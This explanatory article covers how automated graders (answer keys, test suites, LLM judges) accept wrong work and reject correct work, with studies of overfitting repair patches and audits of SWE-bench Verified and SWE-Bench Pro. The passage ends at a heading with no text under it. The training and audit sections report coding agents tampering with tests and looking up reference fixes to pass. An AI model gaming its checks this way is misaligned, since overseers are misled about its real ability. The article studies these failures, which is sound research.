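# Plausible but Wrong: What Automated Graders Miss and Why Expert Judgment Is Needed

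## What an automated grader checks and what "correct" means

An automated grader is any procedure that scores work without a person judging it. AI developers use these graders to decide whether a model's answer, program or essay counts as a success, and they report the totals as the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Automated grading saves a great deal of labour, but it checks only part of what matters, so work can pass and still be wrong.

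*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes what an AI agent (a language model that operates other software over many steps) writes from the state it leaves behind. In the guide's example, an agent finishes a flight booking task with the message "Your flight has been booked". A grader that searches the message for a confirmation will pass it, even if the airline's database holds no reservation. A better grader would query the database, but it would still miss a reservation for the wrong day unless someone had designed it to check the date.

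### Kinds of grader

The simplest automated grader uses an answer key, a stored list of right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes a program that extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its format and tests whether it equals the stored answer. The program ignores the rest of the response, so a model that reaches the right number through bad reasoning gets full marks. It may also reject a right answer written in a different form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2.

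For software, the usual grader is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark built from real problems in Python projects, a solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the ones that succeeded before. A test suite therefore checks only how the code behaves on the chosen inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a programming contest solution that passed its benchmark's whole test suite but failed on a newly generated input.

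Essays and explanations have no single correct answer to check against and no code to run, so developers use an LLM judge, a large language model that reads the output and returns a verdict or a score. Some judges also get a reference answer for comparison, while others see only the question and the response. In either case, the judge normally has only text to evaluate, and wording alone can affect its judgment.

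A rubric limits the judge's discretion. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines a rubric in its best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a grading framework, developed with domain experts, that sets explicit criteria for each score. Grading this way can be simple. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues put the instructions, scoring scale, question and response into one prompt and got back a number, which for school essays ranged from 1 to 6. The judge is still grading text, but an expert has listed in advance what to look for.

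### Specification, check, and two meanings of "plausible"

A specification is all the requirements an output must meet. Many of them usually go unwritten. For example, someone who asks an agent to book a flight probably won't add that it shouldn't cancel the hotel. A check is the part of the specification that a grader tests. An output is correct if it does what the task required, by the standard of a competent practitioner, including any requirements the check doesn't cover.

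People still have to decide what the task required. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a right answer reached through flawed steps. It is correct if the task was to find the answer and wrong if the task was to reason validly, and no grader can determine which the task's author intended.

"Plausible" is more confusing because it has two meanings. Since 2015, researchers on automatic program repair (software that fixes bugs in other software) have used it for a patch, or proposed code change, that passes the tests. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, call a patch plausible if the patched program passes every test in the suite, and correct if it "fixes and only fixes the bug". One of their examples is a charting library that crashed when drawing a chart with no data. The repair tool jKali produced a one-line patch that made the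 drawing routine stop before it drew anything. The patch passed because the tests checked only for a crash, but the library no longer drew the charts.

In ordinary English, something is plausible if it looks right to a reader who cannot test it. An output can be plausible in only one of these senses. The jKali patch passed all the tests, but a programmer who read it would see the problem almost at once. The booking message reads well but would fail a check against the database.

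### Three standards for the same piece of work

People who disagree about whether an output is correct are often holding it to different standards. Descript, a company whose AI agent edits video, built its grading around three standards, which Anthropic reports as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well".

Anthropic's guide also sketches a coding task in which a patch can pass the tests without being a good fix. A website lets people in when the password field is empty, and an agent has to fix this. Two tests check that the site now rejects an empty password and a missing one. A patch that rejected every password would pass both tests and do what the bug report asked, but it would also lock out all the legitimate users. Only tests of ordinary logins would reveal the problem. A more careful patch might keep those logins working but copy the same condition into nine files. The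 project's maintainer, who decides which patches to merge, could reasonably send that patch back.

Test suites can show that the vulnerability is fixed for the inputs tested and, with enough tests, that ordinary logins still work. They show little about whether a maintainer would want the code, so Anthropic's sketch adds an LLM judge with a code-quality rubric to assess that.

### False acceptance and false rejection

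A grader that returns pass or fail can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader passes it** | Right verdict | False acceptance |
| **The grader fails it** | False rejection | Right verdict |

Research papers mostly call these errors false positives and false negatives. The false acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of *correct* outputs that fail.

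Gupta and Joshi found that programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Test suites and LLM judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, though there are exceptions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

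False rejections can distort a score badly. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, whose grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading and the tasks and a switch to a less restrictive setup for the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders of one suite of software tasks, of which 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. In all but one case, the suite's builders had first blamed the model. Counts like this probably understate false acceptances, since people are more likely to investigate an odd failure than a pass.

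### How much a pass is worth

Anyone who relies on a grader wants to know how many of the outputs that passed are wrong. That depends on how many outputs were correct to begin with, as well as on the false acceptance rate.

Let *p* be the share of all outputs that are correct, *t* the share of correct outputs that pass, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that pass. Correct outputs that pass then make up *p* × *t* of the total, and wrong outputs that pass make up (1 − *p*) × *f*. Hence:

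share of passes that are wrong = (1 − *p*) × *f* / [*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the complement of this quantity, precision, which is the share of passes that are correct.

Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, and it grades 1,000 outputs at three levels of difficulty.

| Correct outputs among 1,000 | Correct outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | Share of passes that are wrong |
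|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |

The grader is the same in every row. A pass from it multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 18 (90 divided by 5), which raises even odds to 18 to 1 but odds of 1 to 49 only to 18 to 49. Once fewer than about one output in 19 is correct, most passes are wrong. So a grader trusted on easy tasks deserves less trust on hard ones, even if the grader hasn't changed. With the LLM judge's error rates on the mathematics problems, the share of wrong passes would be much higher, at 29% with half the outputs correct and 78% with a tenth correct.

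The same arithmetic applies to tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. Here the invented references are rare, and a flag corresponds to a grader's pass. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of these tools, treats about 2% as a realistic share of invented references. At that rate, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were correct.

Repeated attempts do not solve this problem. Lu and colleagues show that if a model keeps producing answers until one passes, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the grader's precision and stays there. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on short programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They concluded that some weak models, even with unlimited attempts, could not match a single attempt by a strong one, because too many of the weak models' passing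 programs were wrong. Problems that took many attempts also tended to be harder, and false acceptances were more likely on harder problems.

The table simplifies by holding the grader's two rates fixed. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge answers to more than 4,000 problems. As problems got harder, the judges recognised fewer of the correct answers, while their success at catching wrong ones showed no clear trend. As a result, a larger share of passes on hard problems would be wrong than the table shows. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a judge rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. If the grader in the middle row passed only 51% of correct outputs, 47% of its passes would be wrong instead of 33%. But Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that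 one LLM judge of software patches was more lenient on easy problems, which would make the share of wrong passes rise less with difficulty.

The rates also change with the model that produces the work. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the original tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming tasks, using a much larger set of tests to identify the wrong programs. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, a much stronger one. On the same benchmark, Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weak models' passes was wrong. Both findings are true because Iyengar's rate is a share of wrong programs, while Stroebl's is a share of passing programs. For example, if a weak model solves 10% of tasks, a strong one solves 90%, and all correct programs pass, the two rates above imply that about 12% of the weak model's passes are wrong and about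 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger proportion of them.

### Why developers use automated graders all the same

Human grading is expensive. Dev and colleagues compared LLM judges with non-experts, using experts' scores as the standard. In several cases the LLM judge's scores were at least as close to the experts' as the non-experts' were, and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. The comparison used only three people for each of two benchmarks, and it leaves open how a judge would compare with a second set of experts. But the difference in time and money is too large for any plausible correction to remove. Dev and colleagues also point out that human graders make mistakes.

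Automated grading is also fast and repeatable. A developer can run a test suite after every change and, in a stable setup, expect the same program to get the same verdict. LLM judges are less consistent but still much faster than people. Anthropic advises developers to prefer many questions with slightly less informative automated grading over a few graded by hand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also values the scale and consistency of automated grading, but warns that it pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. It recommends comparing the grader's scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

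The scores are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes a batch of responses to one problem, a grader marks each response 1 or 0, and training makes the responses that beat the batch average more likely. As Gupta and Joshi note, this amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. How much a grading error harms the model depends heavily on whether the model can learn to trigger it. In one experiment they cover, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, the grader had a built-in flaw that rewarded wrong responses containing the word "python". The model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training without the flaw.

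During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), reward can rise while correctness falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which this happens. It also proves that the information available during training is not, in general, enough to detect the wrong answers that the grader accepts. The paper's correction requires audits, which provide separate evidence of whether responses were correct.

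## Patches that pass incomplete tests without fixing the bug

Software patches are useful for studying wrong work that passes automated grading, because anyone can check a doubtful patch by running it on more inputs. In 2015, two research groups did this with patches from automatic repair tools and found a great many of them wrong. Language models now write far better patches than those tools did, but developers still grade patches mainly by running tests.

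### Many programs pass the same tests

A test checks a program on one input, and most programs have more possible inputs than anyone could try. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), describe an exercise from an introductory programming course in which students had to write a function that returns the median of three whole numbers. If each number is 32 bits, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs, and one test suite for the exercise covers six of them. Many different programs could pass those six tests and still fail on other inputs.

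One student's program for finding the median of three numbers passed five of the six tests but returned no answer for (2, 0, 1). The repair tool GenProg produced a patch that passed all six by returning the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number happens to be the median. Given (6, 2, 8), the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. The course instructor had separately written seven tests for the exercise. The student's original program failed one of them, and the patched program failed two.

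Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, a term from machine learning, because the patch fits the tests used to build it but fails on others. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, distinguish two forms. A patch may fix the bug for only some of the inputs that trigger it, or it may make the program fail on inputs it used to handle correctly. The median patch corrected the student's program on every input where it had failed, but caused failures on others.

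### How generate-and-validate repair works

GenProg is a generate-and-validate tool. It needs only the faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails, and it works in a loop:

1. It runs the tests and notes which statements each one executes. Statements that run in the failing tests are the likeliest places for the bug.
2. It changes the program at one or more of those places, by deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. The idea is that programmers who get something wrong in one place have often got it right in another.
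3. It runs the tests on the changed program. If they all pass, it reports the change as a patch. Otherwise it tries again.

GenProg uses genetic search. It scores each candidate patch by the tests it passes, then combines and alters the better ones. Of two similar tools, RSRepair makes random changes and AE searches in a fixed order. In all three, the tests are the only information about what the program should do, so the search does not favor a real repair over any other change that passes.

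### What was wrong with GenProg's 55 repairs

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in open-source C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, retested the published patches. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches gave correct outputs even on the tests GenProg had used to accept them.

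Incorrect patches could pass because the tests relied on what Qi and colleagues call weak proxies, which check something easier than whether the output is correct. For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops, normally 0 if nothing went wrong. A patched libtiff could write the wrong image and still pass. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

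| Tool | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a patch that really passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (deletes only) | – | 27 | 3 |

The table shows two problems that are easy to confuse. Broken checking scripts, which are easy to fix, account for 37 of GenProg's 55 reported repairs. Another 16 defects had patches that actually passed every test but were still wrong because the tests covered too little, which leaves two of the 55. The total of 105 defects was also too high, since 36 of them were deliberate changes to what the program did. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) reports that GenProg had correctly fixed one of the 69 real defects.

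Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting something. They removed code or inserted a command that exited the function or program early. Often only the failing test used the feature containing the bug, so deleting the feature stopped the failure without breaking any other test. In libtiff, a check against oversized numbers had a coding error and sometimes rejected valid input. The patches removed the whole check, which reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

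Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete. It removes a statement, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. As the table shows, it did at least as well as the other three. Kali can't write new logic, so its results show how little a tool had to do to pass these tests. They also show that GenProg's more elaborate search had gained nothing on this benchmark. (The jKali patch that stopped a charting library from drawing charts came from a Java version of Kali.)

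To find out whether better tests would lead GenProg to better patches, Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on those defects. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The stronger tests rejected the bad patches but didn't help GenProg find good ones. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely build the correct patch out of existing code. Another is that most of these programs failed only one test, so a candidate's score could improve only when it passed everything, which left the search without partial progress to guide it.

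Long and Rinard, who worked on both studies, had also built competing repair tools. But Qi and colleagues supply an input that anyone can run to see the failure for every patch they called incorrect. The benchmark was also GenProg's own. Its main limitation is that it covers one set of programs with fairly thin tests, and Qi and colleagues expect deletion to work less well where tests cover more. Still, results for Java were similar. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which three tools patched 47 bugs and fixed nine correctly.

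### Patches on tests the tools had not seen

Smith and colleagues evaluated patches without having anyone judge them individually. They collected 998 faulty student versions of six small programs from the programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers produced the other mostly with a program that generates tests to cover every branch of a model solution. A tool used one suite to build a patch, and the researchers scored the patch on the other.

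They ran GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) on the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. Both tools found passing patches for nearly 60% of the programs. Every patch passed all the tests used to build it, but the median patch passed only 75% of the tests held back. If a program already passed most tests, the tools were at least as likely to break something as to fix it. Patches were better when the tools had more tests, and better with the instructor's tests than with the generated ones.

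The students also overfitted. An automatic system graded them by how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, and it showed them that number but not the tests. When Smith and colleagues ran the students' final programs on the held-back tests, many of the programs failed some. The difference between students and tools was not statistically significant, even though the students, unlike the tools, had read the assignment and could reason about it. The students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. But it suggests that overfitting comes partly from working towards a score, for people as well as tools.

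### Why a search finds the gaps in a check

Suppose a repair tool proposes patches at random. Out of every hundred, one is correct and passes the tests, two are wrong but pass, and 97 are wrong and fail. These are good tests, since they catch 97 of every 99 wrong patches. If the tool keeps trying until a patch passes, it has about a 95% chance of finding one within 100 independent tries, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Since two of every three passing patches are wrong, the first one it finds has a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

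| Tries allowed | Nothing passes | Tool returns a correct patch | Tool returns a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 31.7% | 63.5% |

The tests miss only 2% of wrong patches, but the tool discards all the wrong patches they catch and returns one they miss. Trying more patches makes it more likely that one will pass, but doesn't make the passing patch more likely to be correct. A competent programmer using the same tests would have much less trouble, because most of the programmer's attempts are correct. Qi and colleagues likewise conclude from GenProg that a test suite can be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want to fix it, but too weak for an automatic search.

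The ratio of two wrong patches to one correct one understates how many wrong patches can pass the tests. Long and Rinard counted the patches that two later tools, SPR and Prophet, could generate for the 69 real defects. For 45 defects, the tools could not generate a correct patch, so any patch that passed was wrong. For the rest, there were usually hundreds to a thousand times more wrong patches that passed than correct ones. For PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program, there were only tens of times more. When the tools were allowed a wider range of changes, they could generate correct patches for more defects, but they often found correct patches for fewer, partly because a wrong one passed first.

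Prophet did much better than these ratios suggest because it had learned from past human patches what good fixes tend to look like, and it tried the most promising candidates first. For 15 of the 19 defects where Prophet could reach a correct patch, the first patch to pass the tests was correct.

A modern language model has far more of this kind of knowledge, so a much larger share of its candidates is correct. But selection still does harm when the model can try repeatedly to pass a weak check. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a language model revised 220 of its patches that had failed automatically generated tests, using those tests as a guide. Only 22 of the revised patches passed, and 14 of those failed the benchmark's own hidden tests. Showing the model only whether it had passed, and not the tests, didn't increase the number of patches that passed the hidden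 tests. Some of the generated tests may have been wrong, so the model may have been changing correct code to satisfy them.

Whether a search is worth running depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of up to 8. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero. In the example above, the best number is zero if the penalty for a wrong patch is more than half the value of a correct one.

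### The same selection in training

Training on test results reinforces whatever passes, so it applies this selection over and over, and the model itself changes as a result.

The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, describes a case from its own work in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Its coding agents passed the tests in about 60% of training runs. In the 4% of runs where an agent looked for a copy of the solution, the pass rate was 72%, so training encouraged looking for copies. The pass rate was only 47% in runs where an agent tampered with the tests. The team then added a model that screened out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and a monitor for the agents' behaviour. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved honestly rose from 40% to 61%. Copying differs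 from overfitting because a copied solution may work perfectly well, but in both cases training rewards behaviour that can't be distinguished from real success by test results alone.

It is less clear how far a model's errors multiply during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short programming tasks, rewarding some using the original tests, about three per task, and others using about a hundred extra tests per task. In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and about 48% of the reward for these went to code with real bugs. The rate didn't rise over 400 training steps, and the models had written the same wrong programs before training. Training on the weaker tests barely reduced measured ability. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did find an increase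 when a weak LLM judge graded answers to medical questions. The share of credit given wrongly started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, for models of three sizes. The two experiments differ in the grader, the task and the size of the models, and no one has yet shown which of these differences matters most.

Outputs that pass their tests also become training examples for other models. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from the data used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report.

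### Detecting overfitting patches automatically

Generating more tests might catch wrong patches that pass the existing ones, but every test needs an expected output, and the only program available to supply it is the faulty one. Yu and colleagues give the example of an addition function that subtracts by mistake whenever the first number is 10. A test generator that copies the program's current behaviour will record 2 as the right answer for 10 + 8, and a correct patch will then fail that test. On 224 Java bugs, adding generated tests changed which patches the repair tools produced but rarely turned a wrong patch into a correct one. Language models can write tests from the bug report instead, but in *Auditing Reward Hackability*, 61.9% of the tests they wrote to block wrong patches rejected the human-written reference patch.

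Generated tests work much better if the expected outputs come from the reference patch. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Monperrus and Martinez (2019) caught 274 of 381 overfitting patches (72%) this way and wrongly rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. They also found ten overfitting patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. The method is useful for research, but a developer who already has the reference patch doesn't need one from a repair tool.

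The useful detectors are those that work without a reference patch. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them. Some look for suspicious features in the code, some run extra tests, and some are models trained or prompted to recognise bad patches. The study used the mixtures of correct and wrong patches that repair tools produce, whereas earlier evaluations had often used artificial ones. Ten traditional tools produced 819 patches, of which 129 were correct, and a tool based on a language model produced 170, of which 63 were correct. One detector crashed on more than half of the larger set, which left five to compare.

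LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, performed best overall on the larger set. It rejected 87% of the overfitting patches, but also 55% of the correct ones. Of the patches it approved, 60% were wrong, compared with 84% before filtering. Invalidator, which runs extra tests, accepted 92% of the correct patches but also 65% of the overfitting ones, and took about three minutes per patch. For patches from the language-model tool, no detector did reliably better than chance on the study's most balanced measure.

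Williams and colleagues also asked how many patches a developer would have to read to find a correct one, and compared each detector with reading the patches in random order. If four of ten patches are correct, for example, reading five at random finds a correct one 98% of the time. The traditional tools had produced at least one correct patch for 45 bugs. Reading at random until the chance of success reached 95% did at least as well as the best detector for 71% of these bugs, and at least as well as the worst detector for 96%.

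Those percentages are a little unfair to the detectors, because every patch was correct for 16 of the 45 bugs, where a detector could at best tie with random reading. Without those bugs, the range is 55% to 93%. The comparison also leaves out the 47 bugs for which the tools had produced only wrong patches. A developer reading those patches at random would never find a correct one, so a detector that rejects most wrong patches would save time. All the bugs were in Java, and LLM4PatchCorrect ran on StarCoder-7B, a small model that is now old. A detector built on a current model might do much better.

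But the study does show that detectors which looked good on artificial mixtures were of little practical use on real ones. Reading patches in random order works only because the developer still makes every judgment and can recognise a correct patch. People get these judgments wrong too. Ye and colleagues describe three tools that produced the same patch for one bug. One team of researchers called the patch correct, another called it overfitting, and a third left it undecided.

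## Faulty tests in benchmarks of AI coding agents

When AI companies release a new model, they usually report its score on a public benchmark of programming tasks. Two of the most widely quoted have been SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Both take their tasks from open-source projects and grade patches mainly with tests that the projects' developers wrote for their own use. Like the tests that GenProg passed, these let some wrong patches through. They also reject many correct ones, which became a bigger problem as the agents improved.

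### How a past code change becomes a graded task

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, which also stores earlier versions. When a user reports a problem, a developer typically writes a patch and adds tests to show that it works. The developer submits both as a pull request, which a maintainer reviews before merging. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned 2,294 problem reports from 12 Python projects into tasks, in roughly these steps:

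1. The benchmark's builders take the code as it stood just before the developer's change.
2. They split the change into the reference patch, which alters the program, and the tests that came with it.
3. They run the project's tests without the reference patch and again with it. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are called fail-to-pass tests. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests.
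4. They give an agent the old code and a description of the problem, but not the reference patch or the tests that came with it.
5. They apply the agent's patch and run both groups of tests. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

Many of the original tasks had unclear descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one. It kept 500 tasks without major problems and called this set SWE-bench Verified.

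*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor from the data company Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 projects, and the reference patches average 107 lines across four files. To prevent unfair failures, people rewrote the problem descriptions and added a list of requirements to each. Where the tests relied on particular function or class names, the instructions included them. Reviewers also removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task.

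### Why tests for one change make poor general graders

A developer who writes tests for a pull request already has the patch, so the tests only need to show that this patch works and catch later changes that break it. A maintainer also reads the code, so nobody relies on the tests alone. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study of SWE-bench Verified, points out that these tests were not designed to separate all correct solutions from all incorrect ones. Benchmarks use them for that purpose anyway, on thousands of patches that neither the developer nor a maintainer reads.

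The developer may not have tested inputs that the reference patch obviously handled, so a different patch can pass the tests and still fail on those inputs. The tests may also require something the developer happened to choose, such as the name of a new function, so that a correct patch without it fails. Running the tests with and without the reference patch doesn't reveal either problem, or a mistake that the developer made in both the patch and the tests.

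### Four ways a task can be faulty

Some tests are too lenient. A SWE-Bench Pro task for NodeBB, a program for running online forums, requires that people be able to register with an invitation token and no email address. Both of the relevant tests supply an email address, so a patch that still rejected anyone without one could pass. *SWE-ABS* gives an example from SWE-bench in which the tests used only passwords stored as text. Twenty-five patches passed these tests but failed when the researchers tried passwords of other types.

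Other tests are too strict. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to stop a date-entry form in Django, a toolkit for building websites, from crashing when someone submits a very large year. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) explains that the task description doesn't specify what the form should return instead, but that the test requires exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returned whatever the user had typed would stop the crash and match how the form already treats other invalid dates, but it would fail the test.

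A test can also be wrong. One SWE-Bench Pro task for flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, involves an operator called "is not one of", which should return true when a value is missing from a list. One test checks the number 3 against a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The test requires false instead of true because the original developer had made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses tests from the earlier version, so an agent must repeat the developer's mistake to pass this test.

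Finally, the prompt may omit or contradict what the tests check. One pull request for sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems with the same function. The task description in SWE-bench Verified covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so agents often fix the described problem and still fail. In a SWE-Bench Pro task for the webclients project, a function receives one kind of object according to the instructions, but the test gives it another.

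Strict tests and incomplete prompts overlap as categories. Builders could fix the Django task either by making the tests accept other return values or by mentioning "0-0-0" in the description, so two auditors may agree that a task is broken but categorize it differently. Adding detail to a prompt can also reveal too much. Scale AI later found SWE-Bench Pro instructions that went through the reference patch file by file, which gave away much of the solution.

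### The audits of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem the engineers found. At least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws in the tests or the description that could make a correct solution fail. In 49 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had assorted problems.

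In one of these tasks, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer added in the reference patch but the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

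OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers in training. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some reference patches. Gemini reproduced the exact fix for one task when given only its identifying number. This makes results on strict tests harder to interpret, because a model that has memorized the developer's patch can reproduce the details the tests check. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

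OpenAI's audit was poorly suited to finding lenient tests, because lenient tests let incorrect patches pass and OpenAI had selected tasks with many failures. *SWE-ABS* instead examined 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests, and found that 2,184 of the patches (19.8%) failed a strengthened set. Some of those 2,184 may be correct, because the new tests were written automatically and such tests often reject correct patches.

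Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They gave each task's description and tests to two LLM judges from different companies, and flagged the task if both judges thought some reasonable fix would fail the tests. On a separate set of tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks (23%) in SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

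Hard tasks could explain some of that difference, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the suspect requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 1,331 (61%) now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the original failures were unfair. But a patch may pass the loosened tests because they no longer check something important, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of unfair failures among the rerun patches.

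### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in a public post. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to 8 July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In its automated pipeline, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.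 The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

The two reviews differed most on lenient tests. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline. One likely reason is that a pass gives reviewers less to investigate than a failure does.

Models can pass broken tasks. The best model's score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that failed all of them could have scored at most 70%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lenient tests account for some of these passes, and models may also have guessed or remembered the details that strict tests required.

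Models also copied answers from the task environments, which contained each project's full history, including the developer's fix. In an audit by the startup Datacurve, two versions of Claude Opus looked up the fix in more than 12% of the attempts reviewed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because of such copying.

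### What Datacurve's error rates mean

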